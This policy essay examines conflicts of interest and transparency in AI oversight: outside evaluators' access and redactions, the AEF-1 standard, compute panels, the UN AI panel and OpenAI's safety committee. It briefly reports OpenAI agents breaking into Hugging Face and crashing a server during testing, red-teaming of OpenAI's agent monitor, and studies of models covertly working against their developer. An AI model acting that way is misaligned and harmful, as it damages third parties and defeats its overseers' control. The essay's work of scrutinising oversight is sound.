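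If companies can block reports, the public can be misled even when every published report is honest. Suppose evaluators complete 20 reviews, six of them critical, and companies block three of those six. Readers then see 17 reports, of which three, or about 18%, are critical, although the true share is 30%. There is no sign that OpenAI or Anthropic has suppressed a METR report in this way, but outsiders would be unlikely to hear of it if they had. Announcing each evaluation before it starts would help, as registering clinical trials does, because people would notice if a report never appeared.

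Outside evaluators do publish unfavourable findings. METR published its judgement that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion. In October, METR announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and had found several new vulnerabilities.

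METR has also tried to depend less on separate arrangements for each model. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) set out a plan to assess each company as a whole and combine the results into public reports on the industry. For the first report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read non-public evidence about whether AI agents might deliberately cause harm inside the company. An evaluator that reports on four companies together probably has less to fear from annoying one of them. But according to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, METR first wrote a private report for each company, and each could still approve which of its non-public evidence appeared in the public one.

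### Six days at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let METR and Redwood investigate. Reuters reports that the evaluators had planned to spend two days at the company but spent six, over three visits. They had noticed gaps in the data, and they received a more complete set of transcripts of the agents' actions only on the last visit. If they had kept to the original plan, they would have written their report from an incomplete record.

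OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report. METR and Redwood also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after hearing from OpenAI. They said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed, and they praised the access they eventually received.

METR and Redwood also admitted that, when deciding what to write and what to redact, they took into account that a harsh report might deter developers from calling in outsiders after the next serious incident. This is the clearest statement so far of how dependence on access can influence an evaluator who takes no money. The motive is public-spirited, since fewer investigations would leave everyone knowing less, but it still encourages milder reports, as a fee would. Because they disclosed this, readers know that the published wording may be milder than the investigators' private opinion, but can't tell by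 how much.

### The dispute over editorial control

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" days later. Reuters then reported, from two people familiar with the talks, that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators working in their offices would take secrets to rivals. Measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. One existing contract that Reuters saw could stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

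Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports, only to redact confidential information as usual, and that evaluators could disclose major redactions. More than 200 researchers, including the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, had meanwhile signed a public letter in which evaluators asked for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

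Anthropic published its terms on 15 October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but can't release everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Evaluators are to see that information on the public's behalf and report their conclusions. Reuters describes three tiers.

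| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | Narrowly defined investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator may challenge in public | None named |
| Third | Roughly that of an employee | Similar to the second tier | METR |

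Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops or other hardware, office space, and access close to that of its own risk assessors. They could not see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices, and METR can say publicly that it disagrees with a redaction. These terms are much better than those for GPT-5.6 Sol, because a company that wants to hide a finding must defend a specific redaction against an evaluator who has seen the redacted material.

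The first tier gives evaluators an incentive to please the company they are reviewing. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish once the review is done. The two are therefore judging each other's work. Anthropic has a sensible reason to start cautiously with a new partner, but it could remove the problem by setting in advance what an evaluator must do to move up a tier, such as completing one review without leaking anything.

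Anthropic also says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Another of its evaluators, Faculty, is Accenture's AI business, and Accenture earns money by promoting Anthropic's tools. Accenture is too large to depend much on that income, but the managers who run that part of its business may care about it a great deal.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

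METR's assessment of how fast AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, published on 5 November 2026, shows the benefits of deep access and the drawbacks of redaction. Anthropic invited METR to do the assessment. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews. Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

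Anthropic showed METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, measurements from training, figures on computing power, and its own forecasts for future models. Anthropic could decline individual requests, though Brinsa reports that METR got more access than it expected. METR did not test the unreleased models itself and had not asked to. It relied on Anthropic's records and staff accounts, so it could have missed anything missing from both.

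The main measurement used Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores of successive models rose before and after October 2025.

| Basis | Speed since October 2025, compared with before |
| --- | --- |
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for the main estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
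| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgement of most of the team | about 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them |

At 1.9 times the old speed, one year brings nearly two years of the old progress. The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, so other choices of method can give a figure as low as 1.1. METR offered two explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less finely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

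Anthropic had finished training three of the unreleased models between July and October. thezvi notes that these newer models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9, and that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that Anthropic had made a single jump and otherwise kept to its old pace. An outsider without METR's access would have had a weaker case for acceleration, and had it later.

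METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of Anthropic's speed-up by October 2026. If the pace doubled, Anthropic would have reached about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. METR thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest.

Staff gave far higher figures for their own work. In informal polls on Slack, the company's messaging system, they estimated on average that the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice their estimate for an earlier model a few months before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* They answered by clicking on emojis, and METR gave the polls little weight. Still, the staff's figure and the lower one could both be right. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times faster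 and the other 45% (waiting for training runs, say) no faster, the work as a whole would go only about twice as fast.

### What the redactions cost

METR could publish its broad conclusions freely, but Anthropic could redact anything non-public. METR reported that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the cuts targeted confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

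METR had secured the right to say that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it used that right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers could therefore see roughly where the argument relied on hidden evidence, which an ordinary redacted report would not show them. METR said that the table and remarks elsewhere in the text covered every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. It added that it could not describe some of these redactions clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

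METR found no sign of a bottleneck, such as a shortage of data or computing power, that would stop Anthropic's models from improving further over the next twelve months. This is among the most alarming claims in the assessment, and thezvi notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. METR was not confident in the claim, because its understanding of several bottlenecks had changed more than once as it received more detailed information. Without the redacted analysis, outside experts cannot check whether METR overlooked a bottleneck. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that the redactions also limited how METR could communicate more detailed estimates of the acceleration.

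METR acknowledged that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations and that its own researchers disagreed about how to put it together. It wrote that because the public could not examine the evidence, people had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal". The assessment did not achieve the evidence transparency that Cotra had called for.

The ambiguity of the evidence makes the redactions a bigger problem. If the hidden pages held a single clear measurement, readers would only need to trust that METR had reported it honestly. Because competent people interpret this evidence differently, readers also need to trust that METR weighed it well, and even an honest evaluator can fail to do that. A second evaluator with the same access could repeat the analysis without revealing anything to Anthropic's competitors. If the two evaluators independently reached similar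 conclusions, readers would have good reason to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

METR published its finding that Anthropic's public risk report had understated the acceleration, even though Anthropic had invited METR and controlled the evidence. Many bodies with conflicts of interest don't publish such criticism. But Anthropic may not have minded much, since its share sale was approaching and faster acceleration could appeal to investors. A finding that Anthropic's safeguards had failed would be a harder test of the arrangement.

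### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations. thezvi sets out the terms.

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Main limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would detect them | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by reward | Only that run at first |
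| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests of how models behave | Six weeks, and no public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models, to monitor and debug training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's terms are the most detailed. Apollo will publish two reports, including a list of the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may redact confidential information, even the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not redact something merely because the finding is unfavourable. That rule is hard to enforce because most damaging evidence from inside a company is also confidential. But Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions and whether readers can still judge them.

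Apollo also can't publish anything that rests on conversations with OpenAI's employees unless it can confirm the point independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may say so. The rule protects OpenAI from careless remarks by employees who misunderstood a question, and lying in a formal statement is riskier than lying in casual conversation. But employees are often the only people who know where the problems are, and the rule lets OpenAI decide whether Apollo can publish what they say when Apollo can't confirm it independently.

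Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged in September to match Anthropic's promise of employee-level access. thezvi argues that these agreements fall well short of that pledge, because the evaluators stay only briefly, can't read the company's Slack and can talk only to certain people. None of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. OpenAI acknowledged that the work on its training run was narrower than METR had proposed. It also said that it and METR have provisionally agreed on a second, broader project, and that Transluce may return in early 2027 for about eight weeks with more access.

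Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired, and who had worked closely on the Hugging Face investigation, said the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide things. They have a grievance, but they also know better than most outsiders what an evaluator would need to see. OpenAI had ostensibly fired them for sharing information improperly while collaborating with outsiders on safety. Whether or not the firings were justified, employees who saw them may be more careful about what they tell the next evaluator, and rules about editing the final report can't restore information that employees were afraid to share.

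### AEF-1 and its critics

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI, has written a common standard called AEF-1. The standard requires that a developer have no organisational or financial control over its evaluator. The evaluator must publish a policy on conflicts of interest and disclose any conflicts relevant to a particular evaluation. It can report its compliance on a checklist.

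Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, written to fit the standard, states that Transluce received 6% of its 2025 revenue from employees of OpenAI and 32% from employees of Anthropic, all as donations without conditions. It received nothing from the companies themselves and has never carried out a paid evaluation. Staff who work for a developer, or have a significant financial interest in it, can't take part in evaluating that developer's systems.

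These figures, which few organisations publish, show that a nonprofit can take no money from AI companies and still get more than a third of its income from people whose wealth may depend on those companies. Anthropic's employees gave over five times as much as OpenAI's, and Transluce is now evaluating OpenAI, Anthropic's chief competitor. The donors may well have given because they want their industry watched more closely. But an evaluator that lost 32% of its income would have to dismiss staff, and its managers know this when they decide how to word a report.

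The figures can also miss donors with a financial stake in a developer, because the policy counts donors as a developer's employees only if they worked there when making the gift. The 32% would exclude an outside investor, or someone who left Anthropic the month before giving and still held millions of dollars in its shares.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticised AEF-1 more broadly. When Bak-Coleman criticised the forum's ties to the AI industry in an earlier post, people involved in the project pointed him to the standard. After reading its 19 pages, he concluded that it ignored other fields' long experience with conflicts of interest. Four of his objections matter most here.

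The checklist includes a question about whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work" for the developer or a direct competitor. Someone who left the company last week, or who has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. Medical and scientific journals usually ask about the past few years (48 months at *PNAS*). Bak-Coleman gives the example of METR's November assessment of Anthropic, where the answer was "No" even though one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job. His source is METR's own disclosures, so METR, to its credit, seems to have told readers about the talks even though the checklist didn't require it. But a reader who looked only at the checklist would have missed the most important conflict.

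AEF-1 forbids the company under evaluation from controlling the evaluator, but it has no similar ban for that company's competitors. The evaluator only has to disclose their stakes. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire is now working inside OpenAI. Bak-Coleman claims only that the standard wouldn't rule out Anthropic controlling Goodfire, not that Anthropic does. Two American heart associations are stricter. Members of their guideline panels who have ties to the maker of a competing drug may join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations.

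He also objects that donors can have stakes in AI companies that nobody has to disclose, which is the gap in Transluce's figures. Finally, he argues that the standard can't deal with an evaluator's hope of being invited back. He is right about the problem, and METR and Redwood's account of the Hugging Face report supports him. But no conflict-of-interest policy could solve it, because an evaluator that can sell shares and turn down job offers still needs future access to do its work.

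The forum could easily close most of the other gaps. It could ask about the past four years and about any job under discussion, and extend the ban on control to competitors. In Sah and Loewenstein's experiments, disclosure helped most when advisers could respond by giving up the conflict. Similarly, an evaluator who has to report a job offer can postpone either the talks or the evaluation.

### Who selects and who pays

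In nearly all of these cases, the developer decided which evaluator to let in. In the Gujarat experiment, factories no longer chose or paid their auditors, and the auditors became far more honest. Laws and pledges on AI audits have so far focused more on whether an audit takes place than on who chooses and pays the auditor.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence does not change how evaluators are selected or paid. Independent evaluation is one of the four measures in the one-page document, but Reuters notes that it did not say how companies should have the reviews done. Anthropic and OpenAI have both described their evaluator programmes as ways of meeting the accord, though the programmes' terms differ considerably.

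A legal duty to be audited, such as the one in Illinois' SB 315, is stronger than a pledge because a developer can't drop it. But the developer can still choose a lenient auditor unless the law also restricts its choice. Two California bills from 2025 addressed this problem. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. SB 813, in its original form, would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify developers, and would have given certified developers some protection against lawsuits. Either bill could keep out the worst auditors, but neither, as first proposed, would have assigned auditors to companies at random or paid auditors from a common fund. Approved auditors would therefore still have had a reason to please their clients.

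Copying Gujarat's system would be difficult for now. Factory auditors measured smoke against a legal limit, but Cotra points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies don't make standardised claims an auditor could check. Random assignment also needs a good number of competent auditors, and only a handful of organisations can do this work. Even fewer will be available if companies bar evaluators from working at two of them at once, as they discussed in October.

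A common fund would also change little for METR, which already takes no fees but depends on the companies for access to their models, data and staff. To make METR as independent as the auditors in Gujarat, a law would have to give it, or whichever evaluator the state assigned, a right of access that the company could not withdraw after a bad report.

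## Panels that allocate computing power, and AI boards with conflicted members

When a panel awards computing time, one team gets to use the machine and another has to wait or drop its project, whereas a developer can ignore an evaluator's report. The people best able to judge the bids usually work in the same small field as the bidders, so conflicts of interest are hard to avoid.

### Three public programmes

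EuroHPC, a joint body of the European Union and participating states, gives researchers and companies time on its supercomputers. In August 2026 its executive director appointed 91 experts to a new Access Resource Committee. According to EuroHPC JU's *The Access Resource Committee Bureau holds inaugural meeting to strengthen access* (2026), members assess the peer review of every request for time. The committee also helps EuroHPC assign expert reviewers to applications, rank the applications and divide the time. A Bureau of at most 22 members coordinates the work. It adopted rules of procedure at its first meeting on 18 September.

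Assigning reviewers gives the committee as much influence as ranking the applications. A member who wanted to help a former student could send the student's application to two sympathetic reviewers and then rank it where their reviews put it, so the ranking would look impeccable. A conflict rule for such a committee therefore has to cover the choice of reviewers too.

EuroHPC publishes its access policy, its calls for proposals with their criteria, and a list of winning projects. It has also announced the members of the Bureau, who serve in a personal capacity and independently of their employers and countries. That should stop an employer from giving a member instructions, but a chemist on the Bureau will still recognise a colleague's bid. The announcement doesn't explain when a member must declare a tie to an applicant or step aside, whether applicants see their scores and the reasons for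 a refusal, or how they can appeal.

The US National AI Research Resource offers American researchers computing power, data and models from public and private suppliers. Its pilot has supported more than 800 projects since 2024 and has over 25 companies and nonprofits as partners, according to ExecutiveGov. The National Science Foundation is setting up an operations centre, which the San Diego Supercomputer Center will run with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The new centre will oversee the suppliers and operate the portal that researchers use.

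The universities behind the two centres also lead other large computing facilities, and their researchers may want time on the national resource. These interests would matter most if the operations centre helped decide the awards or had to assess its own universities as suppliers. The pilot has published criteria in its calls and listed the winning projects. ExecutiveGov's article on the new centre doesn't cover who will review requests, which conflict rules will apply, or whether applicants will get scores, reasons and a right of appeal.

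A list of winners is more useful with a list of refusals, because readers can then compare success rates. Suppose there are 200 bids for 100 awards, and researchers at the panel members' own universities win 30. The list of winners would be the same whether those researchers submitted 60 bids or 40. With 60, their success rate would be 50%, the same as everyone else's. With 40, it would be 75%, compared with about 44% for everyone else.

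South Korea's science ministry published more about its contest to develop a national AI model, in which teams compete for state support that includes computing power. It chose five teams in August 2025 and held the first elimination round in January 2026. Benchmarks counted for 40 points, outside experts' opinions for 35 and users' ratings for 25. The ministry released the top and average scores for each part, described the judges by occupation, and explained why it had eliminated two teams.

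One of them, NC AI, had scored too low. The other, Naver Cloud, failed a separate requirement that teams train their models from scratch. The part of its model that processes images used weights (the numbers a model learns in training) from a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba. Naver argued that the core of the model was its own work, and critics complained that the ministry had never defined "from scratch" precisely. The ministry then invited applications for an extra place, but Naver declined to apply.

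Earlier that month, the head of another AI company had accused a third team, Upstage, of deriving its model from a Chinese one. Upstage showed its training records at a public session, and the accuser apologised. In both disputes the teams had released their models, so outsiders could examine them without relying on the ministry. Upstage's evidence settled its dispute because the question was factual, but Naver's dispute was about what the rule meant, which evidence about the model could not settle.

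Two senior officials also had past ties to contestants. Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister, led LG AI Research until 2025, and Ha Jung-woo, the president's senior secretary for AI, came from Naver. LG AI Research came first in all three parts of the round but Naver was eliminated, so the outcome is no evidence of favouritism. A public statement of which decisions each man stayed out of would be more useful here than the scores.

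### One conflicted reviewer in five

A hypothetical example shows what each kind of publication would reveal about a conflicted panel. Five reviewers score two projects, A and B, out of 10, and only one project can get the computing time. The fifth reviewer is connected to project A.

| Project | Reviewers 1 to 4 | Reviewer 5 | Average of all five | Average without reviewer 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
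| A | 7, 7, 8, 7 | 10 | 7.8 | 7.25 |
| B | 8, 7, 8, 7 | 6 | 7.2 | 7.5 |

Project A wins with all five reviewers, and project B would have won if the conflicted reviewer had withdrawn.

If the panel publishes only the averages, readers see that A won by what looks like a comfortable margin of 0.6 points, and B's team has no reason to suspect anything.

If the panel publishes every score under a reviewer number, readers can see that reviewers 2, 3 and 4 scored the two projects equally, reviewer 1 preferred B by one point, and only reviewer 5 preferred A, by four points. But reviewer 5 might be an honest enthusiast, or the only panel member who understood A's goal. Each reviewer also needs the same number across projects. If the panel shuffled each project's scores, readers would see a 10 and a 6 but couldn't tell that the same person gave both.

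If the panel also publishes the reviewers' ties, readers learn that reviewer 5, whose scores decided the result, had a stake in it. They can then work out that B wins without those scores. They still can't be sure that B is the better project, because reviewer 5 could be right despite the conflict.

A keeps the computing time in all three cases. B's team may go from contented to furious as it learns more, but only someone with authority over the panel can change the award.

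A more careful reviewer could also escape notice. The other four reviewers put B ahead by one point in total, so reviewer 5 needs to favour A by only two. If he gives A an 8 and B a 6, A wins by 7.4 to 7.2. Those scores might not stand out, because another reviewer also gave A an 8 and B's lowest other score is a 7. Individual scores make heavy skewing much easier to spot than slight skewing, although both change the result.

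Some panels try to limit the influence of extreme scores by dropping the highest and lowest for each project. Here that would leave 7, 7 and 8 for both projects, a tie at about 7.33. The conflicted reviewer would no longer have won A the award, but he would still have kept B from winning.

### Recusal and appeal

Recusal works in the example because only one reviewer is conflicted and four others can judge the bids. It works less well when several members have ties. Suppose each of the three conflicted doctors on the scanner panel leaves the room when their own hospital's bid comes up. The other two can still support that bid in return for the same favour later, and the minutes would list three proper recusals. The panel could prevent this by barring all three from the whole round, but that would leave only four of its seven members to judge the bids.

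Recusal from the vote also comes too late if a member has already helped write the criteria. *One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026) discusses the Alignment Project, a British government programme that funds research on making AI safe. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio sits on its advisory board and leads one of the 60 projects it funds. LawZero, the nonprofit he founded, received a grant of up to £697,756 for that project.

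In October 2026 a member of the House of Lords asked about the arrangement. The government replied that the advisory board has no role in choosing grants, which is an important safeguard. But the board helps guide the programme's direction. The government published the first call for proposals the day it announced the board, so the board could have influenced the call only if officials consulted its members beforehand. In its reply, the government didn't say what interests the members had declared or whether anyone had stepped aside. Kahl makes no allegation against Bengio and notes that the grant went to the organisation, not to Bengio himself.

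An appeal is the remedy for a conflict that a panel missed or ignored. Daniels and Sabin made it a separate condition of a fair procedure, and the scoring example shows how it depends on what the panel publishes. If the panel published only the average scores, B's team could say little more than that it disagreed. If the panel also published the individual scores, the team could ask why one reviewer differed so much from the rest. If it published the reviewers' declared ties as well, the team could ask for a new average without that reviewer.

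The appeal should go to someone outside the panel. It also has to be quick, because a research grant can be paid later but a supercomputer's hours can't be recovered once somebody has used them. If an award runs for a year and the appeal takes six months, half the time is gone when the appeal succeeds. A programme could keep a small share of its machines free for successful appeals, or delay disputed awards for a few weeks. Both would leave some machines idle, which is expensive but much cheaper than rerunning the competition.

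### OpenAI's 20%

Managers at a company usually divide its computing power in private, and nobody outside can appeal. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. It made an unusually specific promise to give this work 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years.

Both leaders of the team left in May 2024 and OpenAI disbanded it. One leader, Jan Leike, wrote that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute". Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, that the team had never received anything close to the promised 20% and that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly turned down its requests. That summer Sam Altman restated the commitment as at least 20% of computing resources for safety efforts across the whole company. The new version covered far more kinds of work than the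 original team had done and omitted any reference to the computing power secured by July 2023.

The wording matters a lot at a company that is growing fast. If a developer can do 100 units of computing in the year it makes the pledge, and its capacity doubles every year, it will do 1,500 units over four years.

| What "20%" could mean | Units for safety over four years | Share of all computing |
| --- | --- | --- |
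| A fifth of the first year's computing, spread over four years | 20 | 1.3% |
| A fifth of the original machines, every year | 80 | 5.3% |
| A fifth of all computing, every year | 300 | 20% |

The company could publish an accurate figure for any of these and claim to have kept its word. To check the pledge, outsiders would need to know how much computing went to safety, what counted as safety, and what total the company used to calculate the share. If OpenAI had published all three every quarter, the shortfall Fortune described would have been visible within months. Instead, the public learned of it from unnamed sources after OpenAI had disbanded the team.

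Anthropic's figure of about 6% for one week in July 2026 seems to be the closest a leading developer has come to publishing the share of its computing power that goes to safety. The figure covers only research computing. If research used half of the company's computing power and serving customers used the rest, safety would have received about 3% of the total. Regular figures based on a fixed definition would be much more useful.

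### The UN's scientific panel

Bengio also co-chairs the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with the journalist Maria Ressa. The panel decides what to tell governments about the evidence, so a conflicted member could influence which risks they take seriously, even though the panel can't regulate anyone. The General Assembly appointed its 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, according to the UN. The United States voted against, objecting that the panel exceeded the UN's mandate. Ukraine abstained, and Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that Ukraine was worried about a possible conflict of interest involving Russia's nominee.

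Some members' ties to companies were public from the start. The UN's *Panel Members* lists people who work for Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce and the Russian bank Sberbank. Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI, and Google in Anthropic. The biographies are a few lines long and don't include shareholdings, consulting work or research funding.

On 21 September the panel published a brief on the Hugging Face attack. It concluded that stopping the incident did not guarantee that people could keep control of more capable agents, according to the UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). Four days later Byline Times (2026) reported that the panel had ties to funders of OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

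The brief was critical of OpenAI, but it could still be biased. Someone with a stake in OpenAI might want to play the incident down, or play it up if their stake was in a competitor. To allow for this, readers would need to know who worked on the brief and what ties each person had.

The UN already collects much of that information. According to its *FAQ*, members must disclose all financial, professional or personal interests that could create a conflict, but the *FAQ* contains no promise to make these disclosures public. Kahl writes that the UN assessed candidates' declarations before nominating them and agreed measures such as recusal where necessary. If so, the UN may have handled the conflicts well, but it can't show outsiders that it did unless it publishes the measures. Acknowledging conflicts in general terms gives people a reason to doubt all 40 members, including those who have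 none, much as publicity about drug-company payments reduced patients' trust in doctors who had taken none.

Researchers at Umeå University had raised the problem in July, two and a half months before the Byline Times report, in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026). They pointed out that the panel's first report named its funders (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but gave no amounts or conditions of their funding, and no declarations of individual members' interests. They stressed that this was not evidence that anyone had captured the panel. They also disclosed that Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel.

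They also described how other international bodies deal with members' interests.

| Body | What happens to members' declarations |
| --- | --- |
| European Medicines Agency | The public can search each member's form in a database |
| World Health Organization | Members disclose their interests before meetings and reports |
| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | A standing committee reviews them in confidence |

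Tucker and colleagues prefer the first approach, but they say disclosure alone is not enough and also ask for a standing committee with recusal rules. The IPCC's arrangement shows that a body can have a procedure for managing conflicts without publishing the details. Outsiders then have to trust the committee, but they know that someone is responsible for managing conflicts. The UN's AI panel started without agreed rules. CFR's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* explains that governments couldn't agree on detailed principles and adopted a vague founding resolution, which left open how the panel would set its rules of procedure.

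Recusal is harder to apply on a panel that writes reports than on one that scores bids. Members have no single vote to sit out, and according to the first report, no member endorsed every point. An employee of Google DeepMind could stay out of a chapter on safety testing at AI companies and still comment on the summary, which most readers will see first. The panel could partly address this by printing, at the end of each chapter, who drafted it, who stepped aside and why. Tucker and colleagues also want the panel to publish summaries of its meetings and make disagreements visible.

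The UN could have been stricter and excluded people with such ties from the start. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) recommended an expert committee whose members had no direct ties to industry or government. The UN had more than 2,600 applicants for 40 places, so it probably could have found enough qualified people without such ties. The panel would have lost members with inside knowledge of the companies, though it could have consulted such people without giving them seats. The UN says its officials don't review or approve the panel's findings, which protects the panel from pressure by those officials but not from its members' other interests.

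### OpenAI's safety committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards for a model and, unlike the UN panel, can halt its release. The committee is part of the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. In October 2025, the business that the nonprofit had controlled became a public benefit corporation, a company with a duty to a stated mission as well as to its shareholders. The nonprofit kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the restructuring after securing 20 concessions. On safety and security matters, the directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits.

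Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by lawyers and campaigners who consider the restructuring a major loss for the public, assessed how well OpenAI had kept these promises by early September 2026. The best evidence that the committee does its job came from a lawsuit. Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, testified in May that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and had caused other delays by asking for more information. He said nobody had pushed back.

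This is encouraging, since a committee that never delayed a model would be easy to dismiss as a formality. But OpenAI has not published which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. The committee may have made only two formal requests because the company's safety work was nearly always good enough, or it may have let several bad cases through. If OpenAI published the reasons for both delays, outsiders could compare them with later releases and ask why a similar problem had not led to a third delay.

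The committee's main conflict comes from the overlap between the two boards. By early September, every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the company's board, so the nonprofit's board is mostly overseeing itself when it oversees the company. The agreements required OpenAI to have, by late October 2026, at least one more director who served only on the nonprofit's board. It had not named one by the time of the report, though it had added two directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards.

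Vélez and Vince also run companies that are large enough OpenAI customers to appear on its website. A customer wants better models soon but could suffer badly from an unsafe one. OpenAI's board must have a majority of independent directors, and it decides for itself whether an outside interest makes a director less independent. Not For Private Gain argues that most directors have business ties that could affect their judgement. It accepts, however, that the board meets the requirement under a narrow definition, which counts every director as independent except Altman, the only one who also works in management.

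| Subject | What was public by early September 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| The committee's powers | Described in the agreements with the attorneys general, but the contract that gives it a right of approval was not public |
| What counts as a "safety and security" decision | Nothing |
| Delays to models | Two formal requests, known from testimony, without the models, dates or reasons |
| Conflict-of-interest policy | No details |
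| Directors the board considers independent | No list |
| Staff and money for the committee | No figures, and no sign of dedicated staff |
| The committee's role before the Hugging Face attack | Nothing |
| Yearly report on the company's mission | None yet, with the first due soon |

Not For Private Gain assessed OpenAI against 20 commitments and rated it compliant on five. On eight others it could only presume compliance, mostly because there was no public sign of a breach. Three were potentially broken, and the other four were partly met, uncertain or not yet due. The campaigners have a clear point of view, and a more sympathetic reader might grade some items differently. But sympathy wouldn't change much about the eight presumptions, because an admirer of OpenAI would also have had to presume compliance on them.

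The Hugging Face attack is the hardest test of the committee so far. OpenAI's staff connected suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June 2026 and advised that stopping it "was not required". After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later. Nobody outside the company knows whether the committee heard about any of this before the attack. OpenAI has said the committee will oversee the company's investigation. If its members knew about the earlier problems, they have a conflict of interest even if none of them owns shares, because they will be overseeing an inquiry into a failure they might have prevented.

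The committee also lacked a published standard for one of its most important decisions. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, last updated in April 2025, sets out how the company judges whether a model is safe to release. It specified no safeguards for a model at the "critical" level of risk, because OpenAI planned to add them before any model reached that level. By early September, OpenAI had placed its model Astra at that level for cyberattacks but had not updated the framework, though it had promised in August to do so and had described the extra protections it was using. A company that writes the criteria after it knows which model they will apply to can choose criteria that the model already meets.

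The attorneys general are in the best position to act on any of this. They negotiated the commitments, and OpenAI's leaders must meet with their offices regularly, so the attorneys general can ask for the contract, the conflict policy or the reasons for a delay without waiting for publication. There is no public information about how often those meetings take place or what OpenAI discloses in them.
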